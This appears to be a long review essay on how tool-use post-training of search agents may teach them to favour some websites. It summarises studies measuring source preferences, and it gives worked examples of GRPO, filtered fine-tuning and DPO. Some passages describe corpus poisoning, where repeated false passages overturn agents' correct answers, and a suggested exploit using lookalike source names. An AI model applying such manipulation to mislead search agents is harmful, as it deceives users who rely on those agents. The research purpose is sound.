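# How tool-use post-training shapes which sources an AI agent consults and trusts

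## How a language model is trained to search, and what counts as a source preference

A search agent is a language model that sends queries to a search tool, reads the results and repeats until it can answer a question or select something. In earlier systems, software retrieved a few documents once for the user's question, and the model wrote a single response using them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic search as a sequence of decisions about when to search, how to word the query and how to use the results. Search agents now pick products, hotels and scholarly papers, and the user often sees only the few items the agent selected.

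Developers teach models to search during post-training, which is all training after a model has learned to predict general text. This training aims at correct answers, but it may also give an agent habits about which sources to consult and trust, and those habits may carry over to tasks outside the training. It is hard to establish how far this happens, partly because several other things produce the same behaviour, and partly because few studies train a full search agent and then measure which sources it favours.

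### One search task from request to answer

OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) gives the example of a request to find the quietest cordless stick vacuum for a small apartment. An agent given this request starts by writing a query, which might be "quietest cordless vacuum decibels" or might also include the name of a review magazine or retailer. Including the name favours that source before any results appear.

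The search tool then returns a list of results. In the experiments in *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), the list has up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. Most search agents can choose which of these pages to open, so a source can also gain or lose influence at this step. If the agent opens two pages, and the manufacturer gives the noise level as 60 decibels while a magazine measured 72, the agent has to give one figure more weight when it writes its answer.

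So a source can gain an advantage from how the model words its query, which results it opens, and how much weight it gives to pages that conflict. Here, "consult" refers to the first two and "trust" to the third. "Trust" is shorthand for what ends up in the answer and doesn't imply anything about what the model believes.

The sources an agent consults can differ from the sources it trusts. For example, it might open five sites and still repeat the manufacturer's figure. The trajectory, the full record of one task, lists every query and every page opened, but an observer has to infer trust from the answer and any reasoning the model wrote down. Studies tend to cover either consulting or trust. Song and colleagues study consulting, since their agents choose from result lists and cannot open pages. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studies trust by attaching sources to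 conflicting pieces of information, and finds that models rank government above newspapers and newspapers above individuals.

### The usual order of training

Most recipes combine supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT trains a model to reproduce example outputs, which here are the actions in recorded trajectories. In RL, the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes its actions more or less likely according to a reward, usually given for a correct final answer.

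A common RL algorithm for search agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same question, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of five attempts are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.55, so the correct attempts score about +1.1 and the wrong ones about −0.7. In the simplest version, everything the model wrote during an attempt gets that attempt's score, including queries and page choices that made no difference to the answer. If all five attempts succeed or all five fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the answers.

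Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the other, with changes measured against a frozen copy of the model. The model doesn't have to generate new responses during training, which makes DPO convenient for controlled experiments on selection.

*Iris* (2026), a report by Ziyuan Liu and colleagues on the AllSpark team, describes a full training recipe. The team starts each question from its answer, uses the links between web pages to find a chain of facts leading to it, and replaces every name along the chain with a description so that the agent cannot simply search for the name. The team keeps a question only if a reference model fails to answer it from memory but solves it when given the evidence. A stronger "teacher" model then attempts the questions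 using a search tool and a tool that fetches pages.

The team then filters the trajectories, keeping one only if the final answer is correct, the text does not get stuck in loops, and the teacher made at least a set number of tool calls. Another model reviews individual turns and excludes poor ones, such as redundant searches, from the training signal. It can exclude at most a tenth of the turns in any trajectory. None of these criteria concerns which sites the teacher visited, so if the teacher tends to open one newspaper, trajectories with correct answers can still pass the filter, and the student is then trained on that tendency.

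There is some evidence that habits can pass down this way, but it doesn't involve web sources. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) compared customer-support agents that started RL from a teacher-trained checkpoint (a saved version of a model) with agents that started from an off-the-shelf model. The two groups behaved differently after RL. The paper's hypothesis is that SFT had transferred some of the teacher's preferences about how to respond and where to route a request, and that the later RL only partly revised them.

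During SFT, *Iris* masks text returned by tools out of the training loss, which is now common practice. The model learns to produce the teacher's reasoning, queries, page requests and answers, but not to reproduce the pages. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) uses the same mask. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RL averaged 0.431 accuracy on seven question sets with the mask and 0.343 without it.

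A model can still learn source preferences with the mask in place. The retrieved text stays in the model's context, where it influences what the model writes next. A web address in a result list carries no loss, but the tokens the agent writes to consult a source do, including a request to open that address or a site name in a query.

After SFT, *Iris* trains the agent with RL using live search. The reward is 1 if a judge model matches the final answer to the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether it came from a reliable website or an unreliable one. The judge model also summarises each retrieved page, and the agent reads the summary instead of the page. The judge model may therefore do some of the weighing of evidence that appears to be the agent's.

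The team then alternates between fine-tuning and RL, a process it calls climbing. For each question that the current model solves at most half the time, the team takes the shortest successful trajectory with enough tool calls. It fine-tunes the model on these trajectories, then resumes RL. This fine-tuning would further reinforce any source habit that shortens successful searches, although the team did not test for one.

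*Marco DeepResearch* and *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) also use SFT on filtered trajectories followed by GRPO. Jin and colleagues instead apply RL directly, without a teacher, so any habit comes from the starting model or the reward.

### Training on a fixed copy of Wikipedia

Live search is slow, costly and different every day, so many researchers train on a fixed collection of documents instead. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses KILT, a research collection built on English Wikipedia from August 2019, split into more than 29 million chunks of 100 words. The retriever, a model called E5, ranks the chunks for each query and returns the top three. It does not change during training.

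The agent's tool description reads "Searches the web for relevant information based on the given query", but the tool reaches only the fixed collection, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. Jin and colleagues similarly use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with a prompt that offers "a search engine". Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *SimpleWikiSearch*, complain that papers often omit such details, including which copy of Wikipedia the agent searches. Their own offline test environment displays en.wikipedia.org addresses that resolve to a stored copy.

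This training can teach an agent little about sources directly, because every search result comes from Wikipedia. Successful and failed attempts both rely on it, so the reward can't favor one publisher over another. Indirect effects seem more plausible. The agent may learn to word queries to match encyclopedia articles, and it gets little practice at deciding between sites that disagree. Both effects would carry over when it searches the open web.

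With a fixed collection, reward also depends less on searching well. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, found that the widely used 2018 copy lacked the supporting evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions they checked. A model trained with the Search-R1 method still answered 1,697 of those correctly at least once, probably from memory. On 866 of these, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so the training update rewarded searches that could not have found the intended evidence. Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by two to six points, a larger effect than the choice of training algorithm had.

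Agents trained offline perform well on the web. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) compared one model trained on local Wikipedia with another trained on live Google results. The locally trained model reached over 96% of the other's accuracy and trained 13 times faster. *SAGE* (2026) also reports gains when agents trained on Wikipedia retrieval switch to Google Search, and *SearchGym* (2026) reports that agents trained in a simulated offline environment beat a web-trained agent on two benchmarks. But two agents can reach the same answer through different sites, so these accuracy scores don't show whether an agent trained on Wikipedia still favours it on the web.

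### Preference and justified judgement

A source preference is a tendency to choose or believe items from one source over another when their content serves the request equally well. A source is the site, publisher or service an item comes from. Song and colleagues identify a source by its registrable domain, the part of a web address that an owner registers, such as booking.com.

The condition about equal content matters because an agent that mostly picks hotels from one booking site may simply be finding better hotels there. Song and colleagues therefore hide addresses and source names from a judge model and have it mark which of the user's requirements each result meets. They compare only results that meet the same requirements, and they rotate each list so that every result appears once in every position. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) go further in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents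 Trust?*, attaching different source names to content with the same meaning.

Relying on a source can be reasonable, because its record is evidence. In the vacuum cleaner example, suppose the magazine's noise figures are right 90% of the time and the manufacturer's 60%, with independent errors. The two pages disagree, and exactly one is right. The chance that the magazine is right and the manufacturer wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. An agent that cannot check either figure should therefore favour the magazine at odds of six to one, and ignoring the sources' records would make its answer worse.

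A judgement of this kind should vary with the subject and give way when the content itself settles the matter. Some model behaviour does vary with the subject. Khan and colleagues found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers about health and 19% for papers about computer vision. But in Song and colleagues' experiments, agents often failed to set their preference aside, choosing the worse of two items when it came from a favoured site.

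Experiments with matched content can show that a source's name affects a model's choice, but not how much it should. Judging that requires reliability figures like the invented ones above, which researchers rarely have. The same gap makes it hard to judge preferences that developers instil on purpose. OpenAI announced that it had used RL to train its shopping model to "read trusted sites, cite reliable sources", but did not list the trusted sites in the announcement. Whether the result is sound judgement or favouritism depends on how the company chose those sites.

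### Other causes of the same behaviour

Suppose an agent does favour a site, with content held equal. Search training is only one suspect.

Source preferences could instead come from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict general text. Training on millions of pages also teaches a model the reputations of newspapers, journals and shops. Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences tend to rank sources similarly, and they suggest that shared web training data may be the reason.

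The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's request, can shift source choice without any training. When Song and colleagues told five models that a disfavoured retailer usually sells cheaply, the models chose the favoured retailer's item 7 to 23 percentage points less often. Outsiders often cannot read the instructions that affect source choice. The blogger Simon Willison quotes an answer from Claude that places its web search and citation guidelines in blocks outside the prompt Anthropic publishes, though a model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence of the exact contents.

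An agent's choices are also limited to what the search index returns. If one site fills the results, an agent with no source preference will still cite it often. Two identical agents will cite different sites if they are connected to different search engines. Models may also favour an item because of its place in the list. Developers sometimes block sites too. During evaluation, the *Iris* team removed Hugging Face pages that host benchmark answers from the search results and refused requests to open them. In a log of opened pages, the agent would appear to be avoiding those pages.

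Commercial arrangements are the least visible cause. According to OpenAI's help page on shopping research, ChatGPT already receives product data from merchants on Shopify, a platform for online shops, and other merchants can apply to send a direct feed. A licensing deal with a news publisher could similarly make that publisher's articles easier to retrieve without changing the model.

To attribute a source preference to search training, a researcher would compare checkpoints of one model from before and after that training, keeping the prompt, index and result order fixed. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same Llama base, one tuned to follow instructions and the other fine-tuned on traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and found markedly different source preferences. The shared pretraining cannot explain that difference, so post-training can evidently change source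 preferences. However, neither model was trained as a search agent, so the comparison does not measure the effect of search training.

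## Which sources agents favour when the content is equally good

Three studies from 2026 measured which sources finished models prefer when the content is equally good. Only Song and colleagues tested agents that search, letting them use the live web and correcting for differences between the items they found. Khan and colleagues mostly left out the search and put different source names on equivalent text. *Whose Facts Win?* gave models two contradictory records and measured which one they followed.

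### Pairing items that meet the same requirements

Song and colleagues ran 12 models on 4,822 requests, of which 1,500 were for products, 786 for places to stay and 2,536 for scholarly papers. Each agent wrote a query, read the results and selected as many as it judged worth showing to the user.

The team then paired results from different sources when its judge model had marked both results as meeting the same requirements. If a user wants a blue cotton shirt, for example, blue cotton shirts from Walmart and eBay form a pair, but a blue polyester shirt from a third shop isn't paired with either. The judge agreed with human annotators on 85 to 89% of individual requirements, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

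The team rotates every list, so a list of ten results produces ten runs. For each position, the team compares the run that had the Walmart shirt there with the run that had the eBay shirt there. Walmart wins a comparison if the agent selected only the Walmart shirt, loses if it selected only the eBay shirt, and ties if it selected both or neither.

Averaging these results would still mislead, because a source compared mostly with unpopular ones would look popular. The team therefore gave each source a rating using a version of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors from pairwise contests, that allows ties. For two sources with ratings a and b, the chances of a win for the first, a win for the second and a tie are proportional to exp(a), exp(b) and ν × exp((a + b)/2), where ν sets how common ties are.

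A source's preference score is its chance of winning against an average source, which has a rating of 0, minus its chance of losing. For a source with a rating of 0.5 and a tie parameter of 2, the win, loss and tie terms are exp(0.5) = 1.65, exp(0) = 1 and 2 × exp(0.25) = 2.57, which add up to 5.22. Dividing each term by this total shows that the source wins 31.6% of the time, loses 19.2% and ties 49.2%. The agent therefore selects its items about 12 percentage points more often than equally suitable items from an average source, and this difference is its score.

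The team calls a source preferred if its rating is reliably above zero, dispreferred if it is reliably below, and neutral otherwise, so "neutral" can just mean that there was too little data. The ratings are a rough summary of how sources fare against each other. The correlation between the observed results and those the ratings imply was between 0.54 and 0.76, depending on the model and domain.

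### Which sources win in live searches

All 12 models preferred some sources and avoided others in all three domains. Song and colleagues report scores for the four most common sources in each domain, which gives 144 combinations of model and source. The preference was statistically reliable in 110 of them. Among those 110, the median score was +15 points for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones.

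The models sometimes treated very similar sites differently. Every model preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia. For scholarly requests, arXiv scored between +16 and +34, and the blogging site Medium between −5 and −26. The models largely agreed. Among the 20 most common sources in each domain, most models shared a preference for or against 32, and 27 of those had a score with the same sign in every model. Amazon and eBay were exceptions, because GPT-5.4-nano avoided both while other models preferred them.

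Social media sites had some of the lowest scores. In hotel searches, Facebook scored between −19 and −52 and Reddit between −24 and −51. This points to a weakness in the measure, because the judge would match a Facebook post with a proper hotel listing if it mentioned everything the user asked for, even if the post was no use for booking a room. Some of the measured source preference is therefore probably a sensible preference for one kind of page over another. That explanation works less well for Walmart and Target, which offer much the same kind of page.

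The team also tested whether agents pass over better items. They paired items so that one met exactly one more requirement than the other, and counted only the cases in which the agent selected one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from a dispreferred source, agents chose the worse item in a median 68% of cases. When the sources were reversed, they chose the worse item in 2%.

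When both sources were neutral, agents made the worse choice 19% of the time. This is a useful baseline because it includes the judge's mistakes and requirements that hardly matter. A source preference that favoured the worse option more than tripled that rate.

Agents' aversion to some sources seems to lead them to worse choices more often than their preference for others does. In shopping, GPT-5.6-Luna chose a worse item from a neutral source over a better one from a dispreferred source 78% of the time, but chose a worse item from a preferred source over a better one from a neutral source only 30% of the time. Most models showed the same pattern. The dispreferred sources include Facebook and Reddit, so some of the "better" items that agents passed over may not have been better for the user, and the rate for dispreferred sources probably overstates the harm.

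### Changing the label and keeping the text

Two matched items can still differ in wording, detail and style. To measure the effect of the source's name, Song and colleagues removed the web addresses from their result lists, replaced source names in the text with "the website", and reran 11 of the models. On average, restoring the names and addresses raised the scores of preferred sources by 5.8 points and lowered those of dispreferred sources by 5.9. In nine of the models, the web address alone accounted for over 80% of the change.

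These shifts are fairly small next to the median scores of +15 and −18. The comparison is loose because the figures cover different sets of sources, but much of the preference in live searches seems to come from the content of the results. Some may also come from writing styles that reveal a site even without its name.

The team then tested the source label directly by making a model choose between two matched items, one from a preferred source and one from a dispreferred source. They repeated the choice with the web addresses swapped and the text unchanged, presenting the items in both orders, so any consistent advantage for the preferred address had to come from the address itself.

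In shopping, products were 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to be chosen when they had the preferred address, depending on the model. The effect was largest in Llama-4-Maverick, which picked whichever product had the preferred address 82% of the time. The effect was smaller for papers (9 to 21 points) and hotels (3 to 24 points), and three of the 12 hotel results were not statistically significant. The address can have a larger effect when an agent must choose between two similar items than when it selects from a full list, because it can select both from the list.

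Khan and colleagues controlled the content from the start by generating pairs of news stories about the same event, paraphrasing the abstracts of recent papers, and writing a single description for each product. They then attached the names of news outlets, publication venues and 70 online shops, and tested 12 models, of which Song and colleagues had used only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The larger models strongly preferred some sources over others, while the smallest had weak preferences.

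The models' preferences depended partly on the product. They chose Best Buy 51% of the time for groceries and 97% of the time for electronics. The preferences also depended on how the source's name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name and in 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by creating an account or site with a name that resembles a favoured one.

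The researchers' most realistic test used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. The model acted as a news editor and picked one of three articles based on journalistic standards. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets when they could see the names. When the researchers swapped the names, these models still tended to pick articles labelled with left-leaning or centrist outlets, even when a right-leaning outlet had written them. Someone who counted only the chosen outlets could easily mistake this for a preference for certain political content.

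The wording of the task matters, however. An outlet's name is some evidence of its journalistic standards, so an editor asked about standards has a reason to consider it.

### Conflicting facts and repeated facts

*Whose Facts Win?* uses 7,440 pairs of records about fictional people, places and organisations, so that no model could know the right answer from its training. In one example, two records for a woman named Sarah Kim are identical except for her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. The model has to choose between the two dates.

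The researchers measured how likely each model was to give each answer with no sources named, then added invented sources and measured the change. For example, suppose one record gives a date of 1986 and another gives 1987. If attributing the 1986 record to a civil registry and the 1987 record to a private individual raised the probability of the model answering 1986 from 50% to 65%, the registry would have a 15-point advantage. The researchers showed every pair of records in both orders because many of the models tended to favour the record in a particular position, either first or second.

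Of the 13 models, 11 ranked government bodies and newspapers above named individuals and social media users. All 13 favoured a record with a source over one marked as having none. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's sex, age or academic title made little difference. The ranking stayed much the same when models could say that the question had no answer. Most rarely chose this option, even though nothing in the records showed which date was right.

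Repetition could overturn the ranking. The researchers set one government record against two copies of a social media record, attributed to two different users. Every model switched to the social media version, with an average change of 34 points. The change was almost as large, at 30 points, when both copies came from the same user. When the researchers listed two users above a single copy, the change was only 6 points and the models stayed with the government record. The models were therefore responding mainly to the repeated text, and much less to agreement between users, which could have been a reasonable basis for switching.

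Search results often repeat each other. In the earlier vacuum cleaner example, three shops might copy the manufacturer's figure of 60 decibels from the same product sheet, while the magazine's measurement of 72 appears once. The copies add no evidence, but an agent that favours repeated claims would lean towards 60. The experiments used short tables and gave the models no chance to reason in writing, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be in a search agent that reasons before it answers.

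### Stated and revealed preferences

Khan and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources they preferred, and compared the answers with the choices the same models made between pieces of content. For each source, they calculated the percentage of comparisons in which the model chose it. They measured the strength of a model's preferences by the standard deviation of these percentages. The standard deviation would be 0 for a model with no preferences and about 29 for a model that always followed one fixed ranking, because the second model's percentages would be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

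When asked directly about political news outlets, nine of the 12 models scored above 26, which indicates a nearly fixed ranking, but none scored above 22 when choosing between articles. For some models, the gap was much wider in shopping. GPT-4.1-Nano scored 24 when comparing shops but less than 4 when choosing between products from those shops. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 17 to about 1.

When asked directly which sources it prefers, a model can also give the opposite of the preference it shows in practice. *Whose Facts Win?* compared stated and revealed preferences in 195 cases, each pairing one model with one contrast between sources. In 139 cases the stated preference matched the revealed one in direction but was stronger. In 38 cases the model significantly preferred one side when asked and the other side when it had to resolve a conflict. A model's account of which sources it trusts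 is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat search results.

### Missing prices and the prompts that help

When information is missing, agents seem to infer it from the source. In one example from Song and colleagues, a user wanted children's Star Wars clothing for under $50, and neither result showed a price. The agent chose Walmart over eBay and cited "typical Walmart pricing" as a reason.

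To test this explanation, the team added the same acceptable price to both products in a pair. All five models then chose the preferred source's product less often. The drop was 28 points for Tulu-3-8B and 3 points for Qwen3.5-27B. The models still chose that product 59% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. The two products also had different descriptions, so this remaining preference is partly due to content.

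Developers usually can't supply a missing price, so it is more practical for them to try reducing the preference with a prompt. The three studies tested several prompts.

| Instruction to the model | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The source's address has no relation to the product's price | Song and colleagues | Selection of the preferred source changed by −1.1 to +1.3 points |
| A named, dispreferred retailer usually sells cheaply | Song and colleagues | Selection of the preferred source fell by 7.4 to 22.5 points |
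| Ignore preconceived notions about news sources | Khan and colleagues | Little reduction, and sometimes a stronger preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets |
| Choose an Amazon seller by price | Khan and colleagues | GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48% |
| Choose an Amazon seller by delivery speed | Khan and colleagues | GPT-4.1-Nano chose the fastest seller 69% of the time, up from 54% |
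| Assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition | *Whose Facts Win?* | Repetition had less influence, but usually still too much to keep the original ranking |

Telling a model to disregard a source had little effect. Giving it other information to use worked better, plausibly because a model told to ignore the retailer still has to guess the missing price with no new information.

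The successful prompts have limits too. Telling the model that a particular retailer is cheap replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and the developer has to know beforehand which retailer is at a disadvantage. The Amazon result shows that a prompt can change what a model looks for, but it is weak evidence that a prompt can override a preference for a famous brand, because most of the sellers were little-known businesses. *Whose Facts Win?* reports a larger reduction in the repetition effect from combining a prompt with fine-tuning.

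### Are the preferences warranted?

One defence of these preferences is that the favoured sources are better, and Song and colleagues provide some support for it. They compared each source's preference score with the average share of requirements its results met, using the 20 most common sources for each model and domain. The correlation was 0.78 in shopping, 0.60 in accommodation and 0.68 in scholarly search, and it was positive for every model in every domain. With the 30 most common sources, it fell to 0.58 in shopping and 0.47 in accommodation but rose slightly to 0.71 in scholarly search.

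The counts from the test of better and worse items show the same pattern. For GPT-5.6-Luna in shopping, a preferred source had the better item and a dispreferred source the worse one in 7,313 decided cases, while the reverse was true in only 644. Leaving out the undecided cases probably inflates the difference. Still, an agent that chose only by its source preference would pick the better item more often than the worse one.

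The preference scores come from items that already meet the same requirements, which weakens this defence. A shop's good average is a reason to look there first, but not to choose its shirt over an equally suitable one on the same list. That choice would be justified only if knowing the source gave the agent information that the extracts leave out.

Favouring a source is sometimes reasonable even when the content shown is equally good. The ACL Anthology, which hosts papers from computational linguistics conferences, scored between +16 and +47 in scholarly search. Its papers have generally passed peer review, which a user would probably care about and an extract may not mention. When a price is missing, a retailer's usual prices are also relevant if the model is right about them. It is harder to see what would justify favouring one large hotel booking site over another when their listings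 meet the same requirements.

The correlations may also make the models' preferences look better founded than they are. The judge read only titles and extracts, so a site with fuller descriptions would appear to meet more requirements. Social media sites may also have both low averages and low preference scores, and a cluster of them could produce much of the correlation without showing that models can tell good retailers from bad ones.

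There is independent evidence that a source's identity helps predict its quality. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), expert reviewers flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they examined. Of their 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. The flags were concentrated on a recognisable set of domains and were more closely related to the type of source than to how often it appeared.

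A stronger test would compare models' preferences with an outside rating of each source. *AuthorityBench* (2026) uses one such rating, PageRank, which scores a domain highly if other high-scoring domains link to it. PageRank does not depend on the content of any single page, so it is suitable for separating the effect of the source from the effect of the content. But it measures prominence, not accuracy, so a prominent retailer can still publish a wrong noise figure.

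Khan and colleagues came closest to testing this by replacing source names with credentials. Models consistently favoured publication venues with a higher h5-index, a measure based on recent citations. They treated other credentials less sensibly. Some models favoured news sources with more followers, while others favoured those with fewer. Models also often gave different weight to an outlet's founding year and its age in years, though both convey the same fact.

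On this evidence, the preferences contain information about quality, but models also apply them where they shouldn't. In the clearest cases, an agent can see that one item meets an extra requirement but rejects it for a similar page on a favoured site.

### At what stage of training did they arise?

These experiments tested finished models, so the results reflect the combined effects of pretraining, post-training and any search training the developer did. Khan and colleagues state that the preferences could have developed during either pretraining or post-training. The agreement between models doesn't show which stage produced them, because developers share web training data but also use similar post-training methods and sometimes train one model on another's outputs.

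Khan and colleagues tested whether models prefer certain outlets simply because their names often appear with the phrase "journalistic standards" in pretraining text. They searched ten large collections of pretraining text for documents containing both. Fox News appeared in many such documents, but the models ranked it low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. This counts against frequency alone as the explanation. Models may still have learned from what the documents said, since an article may mention an outlet alongside journalistic standards in order to criticise it.

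Tulu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started from the same pretrained model but had different post-training. In a rough comparison using Song and colleagues' data, their preference scores for the four most common sources in each domain differ by about 3 points on average and by no more than 9. This suggests that they inherited much of the preference from pretraining, although their post-training may also have had features in common. The two post-trained Llama models that Khan and colleagues compared were much less alike, which suggests a larger role for post-training. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training on search.

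Song and colleagues also found that newer Qwen and Llama models had stronger preferences than older ones. But the newer models differ in size, pretraining data and post-training, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. In a separate experiment, the team used DPO, a post-training method, to create a preference for an invented source. Post-training may therefore have produced the preferences in released models, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

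## Why training rewards could teach a source preference

The training objectives used in both SFT and RL could teach an agent to favour a site even if no developer intended it. This is largely untested in search agents, because researchers who compare rewards usually measure whether the answer is accurate or supported, not which websites the trained agent favours.

### Copying a teacher's choice of sites

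In SFT, the student minimises its training loss by choosing each action as often as the teacher did in the same situation. If the teacher opened site A in 60% of cases and site B in 40%, a student that fits the data perfectly will do the same, whether or not there was a good reason for that split.

Filtering changes these proportions. Suppose developers keep only trajectories with correct answers, and those that use A are correct 50% of the time while those that use B are correct 25% of the time. Out of 100 trajectories, they keep 30 of the 60 that used A and 10 of the 40 that used B, so A's share rises from 60% to 75%. If they then train on the student's own correct trajectories and the success rates stay the same, A's share rises to 86%. Song and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop if agents' selections become training data.

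This helps if A is the better site. But A's share would also rise if the teacher happened to use A for easier questions. A student that could not tell easy questions from hard ones might then learn to open A more often for all questions.

Developers can also filter training data by how the agent searched. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied trajectories on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. Agents succeeded most often when they both investigated specific candidates and moved between different lines of search. Those that did only one of these succeeded about a quarter of the time. In a pilot study, choosing SFT data by these signals reduced the harm from training on unfiltered trajectories. The signals concern the agent's queries, not its choice of sites.

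In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) used filtering to keep a student model from learning a flaw in its teacher. The teacher, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, often gave a false answer when several passages repeated it. Eight copies overturned 63% of the answers it otherwise got right. The researchers gave the teacher a hint naming the articles that led to the correct evidence, and for answerable questions they kept only trajectories in which it retrieved that evidence and answered correctly. They removed the hint before training the student, so the student learned from searches the teacher would rarely have made without it.

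### One reward for every action

In RL, the score that GRPO gives each attempt, known as its advantage, can be written as:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Standard GRPO applies this score to everything the agent wrote, including any request to open a particular site, so training reinforces or discourages that request too.

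Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a question. Four use site A, and three of these are correct. The other four use site B, and one is correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward μ and standard deviation σ are both 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong attempt −1. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which would give ±0.94.) The average advantage is (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5 for attempts that used A and (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5 for those that used B. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to open A.

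This happens even if the site had no effect on the result. When four of eight attempts are correct, one of the two sites will account for at least three of the four correct answers by chance about half the time. Such luck should mostly cancel out over thousands of questions, but a systematic link would not. For example, if better-worded queries tend to bring up A, A will gain credit that belongs to the wording.

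GRPO avoids the problem with easy questions that affects filtered SFT. All attempts in a group answer the same question, and their advantages add up to zero. If the agent opens A in every attempt at an easy question, A's average advantage is zero no matter how many attempts succeed. But this also makes a settled habit hard to undo. Once the agent always opens A, it has no attempts with B for comparison, so A's average advantage stays at zero even if B would have been more reliable.

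In *STAMP*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how poorly an attempt's result reflects the value of its individual steps. Standard GRPO would reinforce every step of a correct attempt equally, although 83.5% of those steps produced none of the evidence the team was looking for. It would also penalise every step of a wrong attempt, including the 7% that found useful evidence.

An answer-only reward may also teach an agent to accept the first page that states an answer. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary training data encourages this because it never requires the agent to distinguish a much-repeated claim from good evidence. They added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a Wikipedia collection and left the correct passage in place. The copies overturned 61% of the correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 66% of those from the version trained with Search-R1.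 For models the team trained with the same recipe, the figure was 63% to 69%.

The increase is small, and part of the agent's behaviour improved. On questions that each model could answer without the false copies, the team's RL-trained agent retrieved the correct passage 31% of the time, compared with 20% for the original model. But when it missed that passage, it accepted the false claim 82% of the time, up from 70%. RL seems to have made the agent better at finding evidence and more willing to believe whatever it found. The experiment tested repeated passages, so it does not show a preference for any particular site.

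### The 80% benchmark

A model can also learn a shortcut, relying on a cue that predicted reward in training instead of the quality that earned the reward. Song and colleagues propose that source preferences could arise this way, with the model judging an item by its source instead of by how well it meets the user's requirements.

A simple calculation gives a benchmark for how strong such a preference might be. Suppose each training pair has one item from source A and one from source B, training always rewards choosing the better item, and A's item is better in 80% of pairs. The model must later choose between two equally good items, one from each source, whose contents don't favor either one. If it relies on the base rate from training, it will estimate an 80% chance that A's item is better. If it also chooses in proportion to that estimate, it will pick A 80% of the time, compared with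 50% for a model with no source preference.

The last assumption matters because a model that always takes the likelier option would pick A every time. DPO can also push the rate above 80%. It takes the change in the log-odds of choosing A relative to the frozen copy, multiplies it by a setting called β, and fits the result to the 80%. With β at 0.1, the log-odds must shift by ln(0.8/0.2)/0.1, or about 13.9. A model that started out neutral, had only the source to go on and trained to the optimum would therefore pick A almost every time. Song and colleagues test the idea with β at 0.1 and count the more probable option as the model's choice, so 80% is only a rough reference point for their experiment.

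A model usually has some evidence from the contents. If its errors in judging the contents are unrelated to the source, it can multiply the odds from the contents by the odds from the source. Suppose the contents favour B's item at 7 to 3 and the source favours A's at 4 to 1. The combined odds favour A's item at 12 to 7, or 63%. The model would choose A's item even though the contents favoured B's, much as agents passed over better items from sites they disfavoured.

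If a model can judge perfectly from the contents which item in each training pair is better, knowing the source cannot improve its choices. Models should therefore learn to rely on the source most where quality is hard to judge, for example when a price is missing. Khan and colleagues found the weakest source preferences in the smallest models they tested, although weaker models might be expected to rely on the source more. Small models may also know less about the sources.

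Training may still teach a model to use the source when it doesn't need to. Suppose a simple logistic model has two inputs, one showing which item is better and the other showing which item comes from A. Its loss on a correctly ranked pair becomes very small but never reaches zero. Giving the source some weight reduces the loss further on the 80% of pairs where A's item is better and increases it on the other 20%. With long training, these effects balance at a weight of ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives A a 67% chance when the two items are equally good. A language model is far more complicated, but the example shows that a source preference can remain even with a perfect quality signal.

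### Rewards that follow the evidence

Several teams have designed rewards to distinguish an answer based on evidence from a lucky one. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that make up evidence when their searches fall short. For each query, a retriever fetches passages while the model separately writes down what it remembers. The agent sees both and states which it is relying on. It earns reward for answering correctly, following the required format, and giving an answer that matches the information it said it used.

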